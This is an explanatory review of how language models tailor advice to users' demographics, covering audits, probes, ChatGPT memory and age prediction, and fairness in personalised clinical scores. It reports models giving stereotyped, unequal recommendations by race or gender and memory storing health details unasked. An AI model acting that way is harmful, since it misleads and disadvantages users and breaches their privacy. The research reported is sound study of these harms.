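# Personalised and culturally adapted AI recommendations: what happens when models use demographic preferences

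## What it means to fit advice to a person, a group or a culture

People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for advice on questions such as which university to apply to, where to live and what to do with savings. The best answer often depends on who is asking, so developers have built systems that adjust their answers to the user. *Personalisation* means changing a system's output because of information about the particular user. That information can be a goal the user has typed, a detail from an earlier conversation, or a demographic attribute such as age, gender, race, education or nationality.

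If a user asks only how to invest 20,000 dollars of savings, a model can give advice that suits most people, such as keeping an emergency reserve, paying off expensive debt and putting the rest in a cheap, diversified fund. If the system also has a profile showing that the user is a 34-year-old woman in Mexico with a secondary-school education, the answer may mention accounts available there, which is clearly an improvement. It may also favour safer products on the assumption that women, or people without a degree, dislike risk, which is a guess about her. If the model has no profile, but she says that she wants to buy a flat in three years and would have to give up the plan if she lost a tenth of the money, deposits or short-dated bonds would suit her. They would also suit a 60-year-old man in Norway in the same position.

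Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, ran a similar comparison with survey questions about values. Seven models answered with no user information, with a demographic profile, or with a past conversation. The profile made most models more accurate on average, though largely by moving their answers closer to those of the typical member of the user's group.

*Demographic conditioning* means giving a model attributes such as age, gender, race or education, for example in a profile placed before the question, and letting them affect its answer. The flat-buyer's two details are closer to *stated values*, which are what a person says matters to them rather than what others assume their group wants. *Cultural adaptation* fits the output to the norms, values or circumstances of a country or cultural group. In *implicit personalisation*, the model adapts to an identity it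 has guessed from names, dialect, interests or history. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, whose football is brown, whereas the answer to the same question spelled with "colour" should be black and white.

Personalisation also differs from two related tasks that use the same attributes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from adopting a persona, where the model answers as if it were a person of a given kind, and from forecasting, where it predicts what such a person would say. On factual questions, all three should give the same answer. For example, a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive, whether she is the user, the persona or the person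 whose answer is being predicted. On questions of value, the answers differed between the three tasks in all four models tested, including GPT-5.4. Accurately predicting what Mexican women in their thirties tend to say about risk is not enough to give one of them good advice.

Choosing how to invest savings is a *preference-sensitive decision*, meaning that several options are defensible and the best one depends on the person's priorities. *Decision quality* is how well the choice serves the person, judged by correctness, outcomes or fit with their considered values. Satisfaction alone is a poor measure of decision quality because users may be pleased by *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

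### How user information reaches the model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the previous words, written as p(next word | previous words). Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe personalisation as adding the user as a condition, which gives p(next word | previous words, user).

The simplest way to supply that extra condition is to put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Users do this when they describe themselves, and developers do it with standing instructions that precede every conversation. Stored memory mostly automates the same process. OpenAI says ChatGPT can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and may add relevant information from earlier conversations to new ones.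 A remembered remark then works much like one the user has just typed. Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's internal numerical settings, for instance using one person's ratings of earlier answers, so the adaptation no longer depends on text in the prompt.

The risks depend on how a system learns about its user. Kirk and colleagues expect profiling and invasions of privacy to be more likely when a system picks up traits implicitly, while explicit ratings tend to entrench the tastes a user already has. Users can correct a system's guesses only if they can see them. The technology news site The Decoder reported that a newer version of ChatGPT's memory keeps a summary of the user, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which the user can read and correct.

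### Fact, proxy or irrelevance

Whether an attribute belongs in an answer depends on its role. Sometimes it is a fact that changes the right answer. Age largely determines the number of years until retirement, and someone with three years left has less time to recover from a market fall than someone with thirty. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from law and public life. The compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men. An American employer with a no-headwear rule may refuse a baseball cap at an interview but has to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of test questions for fairness in language models and found that 32 treated differences between groups as something to eliminate. By that standard, a model that wrongly gives men and women the same answer about the draft would seem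 fair.

At other times the attribute is a proxy for a preference that the system has not observed. Gender, for example, at most correlates with tolerance for losses. A Muslim saver may or may not want to avoid accounts that pay interest, and the system could find out by asking one question. Chien and Danks (2023), in *Fairness Vs. Personalization*, call sensitive attributes "problematic and coarse proxies for values", and they are about as critical of behavioural data. People search for things for homework, or to argue the other side, so two users with identical search histories can hold quite different values.

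A demographic attribute is often irrelevant to the advice a person needs. A saver's race, for example, doesn't change an index fund's fee or how compound interest works.

Whether a demographic attribute is a relevant fact, a proxy or irrelevant depends on the question, so no list of permitted attributes can settle it in advance. For example, sex is a relevant fact in a question about the military draft, a proxy in one about appetite for risk, and irrelevant in one about a fund's fee.

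The phrase "demographic preferences" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean preferences that members of a group hold, such as a taste for safe investments, or a preference for some groups over others, as when a model approves loans more readily for applicants of one race. The first kind can lead to the second. If a model leaves higher-return options out of its answers to women because of their supposed preference for safety, it treats them worse.

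### The ecological fallacy

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each face a choice between options A and B. In the first group 60% prefer A, and in the second 40% do. An adviser who recommends A to everyone is right for 1,000 of the 2,000 people, or 50%. An adviser who recommends A to the first group and B to the second is right for 1,200, or 60%.

Although more people get the right advice overall, some are worse off. Nothing changes for the first group. In the second, the 600 people who wanted B now get it, but the 400 who wanted A no longer do. In each group, 40% of the members receive the wrong recommendation.

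The ecological fallacy is inferring something about one member of a group (this person prefers A) from a true statement about the group (most of its members prefer A). Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, cite a 1950 paper by Robinson for the idea and apply it to language technology. One can use the share of members who prefer A as a base rate, a starting estimate for someone about whom one knows nothing else, without committing the fallacy, as long as one doesn't treat it as knowledge of the person.

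Asking people what they prefer could work better. If they report their own preference correctly nine times out of ten, following their answers is right for 90% of them, and knowing their group doesn't improve the recommendation. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a person who says "A" prefers A with probability 93% in the first group and 86% in the second, so A is the right advice for both. Group membership should override a person's own answer only if such answers were right less than 60% of the time.

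Orlikowski and colleagues found a similar redundancy when they trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would judge whether online comments were toxic. The model had a separate component for each person, and adding components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. Randomly assigned groups did about as well as the real ones. *ExpertIVS* (2026) reports the same pattern for simulated survey answers. Demographics were a useful starting point when there was no direct evidence of a person's values, but were largely redundant when there was.

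But indirect evidence about a person is weaker than a direct answer. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, now an old model, predict people's answers to survey questions. It scored 54.8% with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics alone, 60.6% with fifty of the person's other opinions and 63.5% with two hundred. A long list of someone's views on religion and migration may reveal little about how they want to invest, which is a reason to ask them directly.

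Real groups differ more on some questions than on others. On basic values, they overlap a lot. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three international surveys and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. The largest survey covered 62 countries and nearly 85,000 people.

### The case for personalisation and the case against

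*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and Röttger, 2023) gave an early version of the case for and against personalisation, which grew into the 2024 article. Kirk and colleagues argue that a model with information about its user needs fewer prompts and gives more useful answers. For example, a tutor can start from what the pupil already knows, and a financial assistant can take account of the user's budget and tolerance for risk. They also say personalisation can better include speakers of dialects and people with disabilities, whom standard systems serve badly.

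Their most far-reaching argument is that a model that treats everyone alike still has a default way of treating them, which developers have typically set using feedback from fewer than a hundred people. An early OpenAI system, asked what a wedding looks like, put Western customs first. Current models lean the same way, though less strongly. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and compared the replies with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical answers, average agreement was 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians, and 0.04 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their income than for those who felt least comfortable. Better-educated people also matched the models more closely. These gaps are modest but mostly run in one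 direction, so withholding user information does not produce a neutral answer.

Using group labels does not necessarily make advice fit the individual. Wightman and colleagues calculated that country and fifteen social and demographic attributes together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in how closely individuals agreed with a given model. Most of the variation was between people who could not be distinguished by those attributes.

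The main objection to tailoring advice in this way is stereotyping. Kirk and colleagues use the terms essentialism and profiling for systems that sort people into categories without their consent and then draw conclusions about them from those categories. Chien and Danks focus on unequal service. In their example, a user whose search history is all about cats types "bengal toys". If the system has narrowed its results so far that even several searches about dogs won't bring up toys for a Bengal dog, some information is in effect inaccessible to that user. They propose that any user should be able to reach any existing piece of information within a fixed, reasonable number of queries.

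ChatGPT's memory can contain private information about its users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked. Of all the entries, 28% contained personal data as defined by European data-protection law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Such information would also be useful for manipulation. Kirk and colleagues warn that fraud, political persuasion and advertising could exploit intimate knowledge of a person's weak points.

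Kirk and colleagues point out that the benefits and risks of personalisation often have the same source. For example, the more useful an assistant is, the more easily users come to depend on it. They do not try to rank these benefits and risks by likelihood or severity. They propose nested limits on personalisation. The law prohibits some adaptations, such as a model tailored to incite genocide. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits, for example on partisan content. Users can adjust whatever remains, such as style or reading level.

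These bounds mostly concern objectionable content, so they would not rule out an investment answer skewed by a guess about gender. Jin and colleagues offer questions that fit such a case better: whether the tailored answer leaves the user better off, whether using the attribute breaks privacy or discrimination law, and whether users know about the practice and have agreed to it. They consider the football answer harmless and helpful. They condemn a model that gives worse educational help to users from poorer backgrounds, and they find mixed effects when a model tells believers in misinformation what they want to hear.

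### Harm through allocation and harm through portrayal

*Allocative harm* is an inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs. *Representational harm* is a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or otherwise unfair portrayal of someone because of their identity. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines the two in roughly these words and notes that representational harm often leads to allocative harm.

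Advice can cause allocative harm without representational harm, and vice versa. If two savers in the same position ask the same question, and only one of them hears about the fund with the higher expected return, the harm is allocative, even if the wording is polite. If both hear about it, but one answer adds that women usually feel safer with something simple, the harm is representational, because that answer stereotypes women. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count even positive and neutral generalisations as stereotyping when they present the members of a group as all alike, and give the "model minority" myth as an example. They distinguish stereotyping from demeaning a group and from erasure, which means ignoring socially meaningful differences. An account of weddings that mentions only Western ones comes close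 to erasure, so a system with no personalisation can also cause representational harm.

### Changing only the identity

Researchers test whether identity affects advice with a *counterfactual audit*, which changes only the identity in a request and measures how the output changes. This is harder with implicit personalisation, because researchers cannot directly change what a commercial model infers about the user. Jin and colleagues instead rewrite a question in the style of another group, keeping its meaning, and compare the answers pair by pair. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the user's apparent background has affected them.

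Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, carried out such an audit with about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots. In each request, a user asked which universities or neighbourhoods to consider. Some versions gave no hint of race, some hinted at it through dialect or an organisation the user had volunteered for, and some stated it. The researchers then looked up what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race. Requests with no hint of race produced recommendations close to those for White users, so other users had to disclose more about themselves to get answers that fitted them equally well. The chatbots' descriptions of places also varied by race. When dialect was the only cue, they described neighbourhoods as "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" to Asian users.

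An audit of this kind can detect a difference in advice but not whether the difference is justified. A retirement plan, for example, should change if the user's age changes from 30 to 60. The result also depends on how the tester signals identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), switching cues for the same group changed the estimate by as much as the difference between groups, and sometimes reversed its direction. An audit that uses only one cue may therefore measure the effect of that cue rather than the effect of the identity it signals. Results for dialect differed most from those for other cues, perhaps because dialect changes the wording and formality of the request as well as the apparent speaker.

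## How a system learns or guesses who the user is

Unless users state their age, race or gender, a chatbot can only guess these traits from the text it receives and, in some products, from a record of how they use their account.

Researchers can find out what a model has inferred about a user by asking it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared four kinds of cue and asked three models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows the share of requests for which each model answered "Black" when the cue indicated a Black user. The results for first names are given as ranges because they come from different lists of names.

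| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in a memory note | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A model may decline to name a user's race or gender even when it has inferred it, so researchers also use *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether the user is a man or a woman. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports that probes found patterns for gender, age, education and social class in several open chatbots. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it when it answers.

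### Direct statements, profile fields and saved memory

An explicit label is by far the strongest cue in the table, but it can still mislead. People ask questions on behalf of a parent, share accounts and paste in other people's messages. They can also enter wrong details in a profile, as when a 14-year-old gives an adult's date of birth.

Stored memories also introduce errors. OpenAI says that saved memories tend to become outdated. For example, a note that the user is travelling to Singapore in July is no longer useful in September. ChatGPT also picks up passing remarks from past chats, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

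In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study of 80 users' ChatGPT memories, 84% of the entries were based directly on the user's own words or context. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as health or religion unless the user asks, yet it had stored health information about 35% of the participants.

### Names

A name can reach the model through a signature, an account or a memory note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, then applied them to conversations that gave only a name. For the French model Magistral, the gender probe correctly ranked a random pair of typically male and typically female first names about 99% of the time. The race probe did almost as well at separating surnames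 most common among Black and White Americans.

This seems to conflict with the low figures for names in the table, but both the models and the tests differ. The probe only had to separate two groups of highly distinctive names, while the models in the table could answer "unknown". Most people's names are less distinctive, and some identities are barely reflected in names. For non-binary users, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, could only choose names that didn't clearly point to either gender. They relabelled the group "unisex" because such a name doesn't make someone non-binary.

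### Dialect and writing style

A user's dialect shows in their grammar and vocabulary. Dialect is an unreliable signal of race, since many Black Americans do not use African American Vernacular English and some of its speakers are not Black. It can also change a model's advice even when the model does not infer the user's race. OLMo never inferred that a user writing in the dialect was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models, apparently because it was responding to the wording itself.

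Much smaller features of style can also affect a probe's predictions. In an informal 2026 experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, adding one emoji to a neutral message changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant cases, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the predicted level of education. The gender probe was so biased towards "male" that it gave roughly even odds for a message from "a mum of three", which makes its outputs a poor guide to any real user's gender.

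### Occupations and interests

Models have learned a lot about which groups tend to do what. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the gender signal in the Chinese model Qwen3 14B when a user mentioned a job, and found that it correlated closely (0.87) with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. The signals also matched popular stereotypes about sports, food, music and cars. They may be wrong for a particular user, such as a male nurse.

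These associations can affect advice that a model would refuse to give if the user asked for it openly. GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. When its memory instead listed sports that people associate with men, and it had to choose between two stereotyped occupations, it picked the typically male one 83% of the time. It did so less often when the sports were associated with women.

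In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found similar shifts in film recommendations. They gave five open models pairs of conversations on the same topics, then asked for five films. One conversation in each pair included cultural references, hobbies or slang typical of a group, and the other did not. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations of all five models. Cues for White users did not significantly change any model's recommendations. This fits Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that recommendations for unidentified users resemble those for White users.

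### When interests contradict a stated identity

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested what happens when stereotypical cues accumulate, including when they contradict what the user has said. It used 14,000 artificial conversations built from templates. A simulated user introduced themselves, then asked for advice over six rounds, each about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread or watching films, and others used items that stereotypes link to one group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men. The introduction either stated an identity or gave none. The stated identity sometimes conflicted with the stereotype, as when users who said they were men discussed hobbies such as clothing design. The tests covered three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and 13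 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions. After each one, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the model's activity at that point. The probes learned to match this activity to the stated group, or to "no information" if the user had stated none, and reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then added the same unfinished sentence after one, three and six rounds of conversation. The training data contained no foods or hobbies, so if a probe predicted "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the model's activity had come to resemble its activity after a user says "I am Asian".

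When users stated no race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe predicted "Asian" for 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when one of these users asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

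Stating an identity reduced stereotyping but didn't always prevent it. When users' interests clashed with their stated gender, the probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations. Gemma was more prone to stereotyping. For users who said they were White or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time.

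The experiment doesn't establish why models sometimes follow the stereotype over what the user said. A likely reason is that these models keep no separate record of what users say about themselves. Their activity reflects the whole conversation, so six later cues can outweigh one early sentence. A stated identity can also fade even without conflicting cues. By the end of a neutral conversation with OLMo, the probe recovered the user's stated age only 67% of the time. Users in the experiment always stated their identity first, so it's unclear whether correcting the model after the stereotypical remarks would work better.

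Researchers can also use the probe to change the model's activity, which is called steering. Neplenbroek and colleagues multiplied the probe's weights for the stated group by a chosen factor and added the result to the activity in some of the model's layers before it answered. The model then treated the stated group as the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the factor was too large, the answers consisted only of the group's name.

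Steering worked much less well for users who had stated no identity. Pushing the activity towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions, such as the request for a festival story. This is a serious limitation because most people don't begin a conversation by stating their race or gender.

Yan and colleagues had more success removing a signal than adding one. They measured how a cue changed the model's activity relative to a neutral conversation and subtracted that change while the model wrote its recommendations. This often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. Removing the effect of one attribute while leaving another intact worked only for some models and attributes. Both techniques require access to a model's internal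 activity, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot cannot apply them.

### Inference from real conversations

Guessing is easier from templates full of references to miso soup and K-pop than from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 real chatbot conversations from people who had reported their own demographics. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than those in the 2025 experiment, guessed seven attributes from one set of these conversations. It beat the strategy of always naming the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. For education, it scored 33%, while that strategy would have scored 60%.

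The researchers then gave three smaller models each conversation, followed by questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Between individual conversations, salary recommendations differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the answer. A chat about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while one about job hunting lowered it. Some effects had no obvious explanation. For example, the models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor after a chat about pets.

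Topic can therefore produce a group difference even if the model has inferred nothing about the group. Younger people talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But topic is only part of the explanation, since taking it into account reduced the apparent influence of demographic attributes by a median of 14%. The participants were paid volunteers, and each test used a single conversation, whereas ChatGPT's memory can draw on years of conversations.

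### Different cues, different conclusions about bias

Two studies from January 2026 measured how much the choice of cue affects an audit's conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used 14.8 million prompts asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on race or gender. For each question, they calculated how much each cue changed the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue, then compared these changes across cues.

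Different lists of names for the same group produced nearly identical patterns of change, with a correlation of about 0.99, but dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the other cues. Switching the type of cue for users of the same race changed the pattern more (a correlation of 0.66) than switching the race with the same type of cue (0.98).

The direction of bias also varied by cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue indicated significantly better or higher outcomes for Black users while another indicated the reverse. Gender reversals also appeared in eight combinations. Measured against the direction that most cues agree on, an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

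Part of the explanation is that a model may not infer the identity a tester meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White. The race the testers meant to signal made no significant difference once the inferred race was taken into account. The prompt's readability also predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

Weeber and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 1,666 questions. The tasks included health, legal and salary advice, checking medical claims, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues. The researchers signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit label, placed in either the developer's standing instructions or the user's message. The other two used a past conversation,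 either real or artificial.

Answers under the different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations compared the answers themselves, not how they changed from an answer given without a cue. Some questions get a "yes" or a high salary whoever asks, and that alone makes the answers correlate, so these figures are less reassuring than they look beside the other study's.

The conclusions about bias varied far more. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, a name in the standing instructions produced a significant difference between groups in one, real conversation histories in nine, and an explicit label in the user's message in 20. On some questions, older users received salary recommendations up to 5,000 dollars higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a request to take it into account, which people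 may well intend when they mention their age or gender.

An audit that uses only names can therefore miss differences that other cues reveal, and one that uses only explicit labels can overstate the effect on users who never state their identity. Both studies recommend using several cues. Auditors should report the result for each cue separately, because an average could hide opposite effects. They should also check whether the model recognises the intended identity, and what else the cue changes, such as the length, topic or formality of the request.

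### When an inferred identity changes the answer

A model can infer something about a user and still give much the same advice. In 2026 an independent experimenter tested this informally on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended about 147,500 dollars to the first user and 145,000 to the second, though it later estimated their incomes at 800,000 dollars or more and around 85,000 respectively. Claude showed the same general pattern. In 40 replies about chest symptoms, the models always advised the user to take the symptoms seriously and seek an evaluation, regardless of the name in the request.

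Inferred identity had more influence on matters of taste. A book request written in a chatty tone with emojis was more likely to bring romance, while a blunt version brought more science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness more for users who seemed female, and adventure and nightlife more for users who seemed male. The experimenter's explanation is that training has taught these models to ignore identity where using it would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like ordinary personalisation.

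That is plausible, but the tests were small. Chest symptoms call for a medical evaluation regardless of who has them, so the question left little room for bias to appear. A chatty message may also suggest a taste for light reading, whatever the user's gender. GPT-5 chose occupations based on remembered sports, which shows that inferred gender could affect something as consequential as career advice, at least in an earlier model.

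### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI openly infers users' ages and changes ChatGPT's behaviour as a result. It began introducing this age prediction system in January 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and the account's age. Its estimate can override the date of birth the user gave.

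Since August 2026, OpenAI has used the estimate to decide who gets a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI enrols anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone the system predicts to be under 18. Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. It also limits material such as graphic violence and extreme dieting, and reminds users more often to take breaks.

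The system can mistake adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults. A misclassified adult can see and correct the age category in the account settings, but may have to send a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it. OpenAI says on its help page that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rates there.

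The opposite mistake leaves a teenager without the extra protections. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on test accounts that had been registered as adults' accounts. None switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may not behave like those of real teenagers, so this doesn't give a general error rate. But it shows that a chatbot can acknowledge a user's stated age in conversation while the system that sets the account's protections still treats the user as an adult.

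## Group attributes as inputs to a prediction model

The effect of using group attributes is easier to measure in prediction models than in chatbot recommendations. A hospital eventually learns which patients had a disease, and a lender learns which borrowers repaid, so researchers can train the same model with and without sex, age or race and count its mistakes in each group. Film and career suggestions have no correct answer to check against, which makes it hard to tell whether guessing a user's gender improves them.

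### How a risk score uses an attribute

Many medical and credit scores are weighted sums. The model starts from a base number, adds or subtracts points for each fact about a person, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. Logistic regression, a common method of this kind, also converts the total into a probability, with a total of zero meaning 50%. To include sex, developers add a variable that equals 1 for women and 0 for men. Training then determines how many points the model adds or subtracts for women.

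Training adjusts the points to minimise the total loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the true outcomes, across everyone in the training data. Giving the extra variable zero points produces the same model as leaving it out, so adding the variable can't raise the lowest possible total loss. The loss for a particular group can still rise. For example, training will usually favour a change that causes five more mistakes among older women but prevents twenty among everyone else. The loss can also rise for new patients, because some patterns in the training data arise by chance from who was included.

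### Two conditions for fair use

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes that people who report personal characteristics should, at a minimum, get more accurate predictions in return. It compares a personalised model, trained with group attributes, with a generic model trained without them.

Let R_g(h) be the risk of model h for group g, meaning its average error on members of that group. Write h_0 for the generic model, and h_g for the personalised model's predictions when a person reports belonging to group g. The model uses the attributes fairly if it meets two conditions:

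- *Rationality*: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0) for every group g. Each group does at least as well as it would under the generic model.
- *Envy-freeness*: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′. No group would do better by reporting another identity.

If rationality fails for a group, its members have a reason to withhold the information. If envy-freeness fails, they have a reason to lie.

Both conditions concern group averages, so they don't protect every individual. In the earlier example of 2,000 people choosing between A and B, tailoring the advice to each group meets both conditions but leaves 400 people worse off.

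### Why an additive score can fail a whole group

Suriyakumar and colleagues use an invented example of 101 people in four groups to show how a model can break these conditions. Positives are the people who have the condition the model should detect, and negatives are those who don't.

| Group | Positives | Negatives | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
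| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model has no inputs that distinguish these people, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them. Negatives outnumber positives by one, so it predicts "negative" for everyone and makes 50 errors. Adding age and sex cuts the total to 24, but all 24 errors are for young women, for whom the generic model made none.

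The reason is that the score adds up separate points for sex and age. Call the base number b, the points for being female f and the points for being young y. Old men get only the base number, so classifying them correctly requires b to be negative. Old women are positives, so b + f must be positive. Young men are also positives, so b + y must be positive. The score for young women is

b + f + y = (b + f) + (b + y) − b.

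Both brackets are positive, and subtracting a negative number increases their sum, so the total is positive. For example, if b = −1, f = 2 and y = 2, old men score −1, old women and young men score 1, and young women score 3. The model is most confident about young women, the one group it always gets wrong.

No other choice of points makes fewer errors overall. An additive score has to misclassify at least one of these four groups, and misclassifying young women produces the fewest errors because they are the smallest group. Both fair-use conditions fail, because young women would do better under the generic model or by claiming to be old men.

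Developers can fix this problem by adding a separate term for people who are both young and female. With the numbers above, a term worth −4 points brings young women's score down to −1, and the model makes no errors. Real cases are harder, because a group may need different points for its symptoms or test results as well as a different starting score. Developers can also have to choose between two models that help different people. In another of Suriyakumar and colleagues' invented examples, using one clinical feature prevents 15 errors, all in group B, while using the alternative prevents 10, all in group A, so a developer who looks only at the total will choose the first feature, which doesn't help group A.

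### Results from clinical data

The same pattern appeared when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding sex and age group reduced the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

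The overall improvement amounts to only about eleven patients, and the losses to about three of the 123 older women and one or two of the 49 younger men. More worryingly, on patients the model had not seen, the personalised model's overall error rate was one percentage point higher than the generic model's, no group did better, and the worst-affected group's error rate rose by 9.6 points. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same data in *Participatory Personalization in Classification* and found an overall gain of 0.1 points. For this task, adding age and sex in the usual way did little or nothing to improve predictions for new patients on average.

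Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on six clinical datasets, covering problems such as heart disease and death in intensive care. One set of models used logistic regression with separate points for each attribute, a standard way to build clinical scores. With these models, at least one group had a statistically significant loss or reason to misreport in four of the six datasets. The number rose to five when the researchers judged the models by how well they ranked patients, or by how closely predicted risks matched actual rates.

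The significance threshold was 10%. Without a correction for multiple tests, testing four groups at that threshold would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time, even if the attributes harmed nobody. The counts are therefore better evidence that such harm happens than of how common it is.

More flexible models, either with a term for every combination of attributes or trained separately for each group, did not reliably solve the problem. The best method varied by dataset, and fixing a problem for one group sometimes created one for another. In a dataset of heart patients, adding terms for combinations of age and sex removed the harm to older men but introduced harm to older women.

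The most detailed of these tests used data on 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, about half of whom died in intensive care. The model predicted who would die, using 78 medical features plus sex and race (White, Black or other). Including sex and race reduced the overall error rate on new patients by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but significantly increased errors for Black men and for men in the "other" category. The error rate for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported their race as either White or Black.

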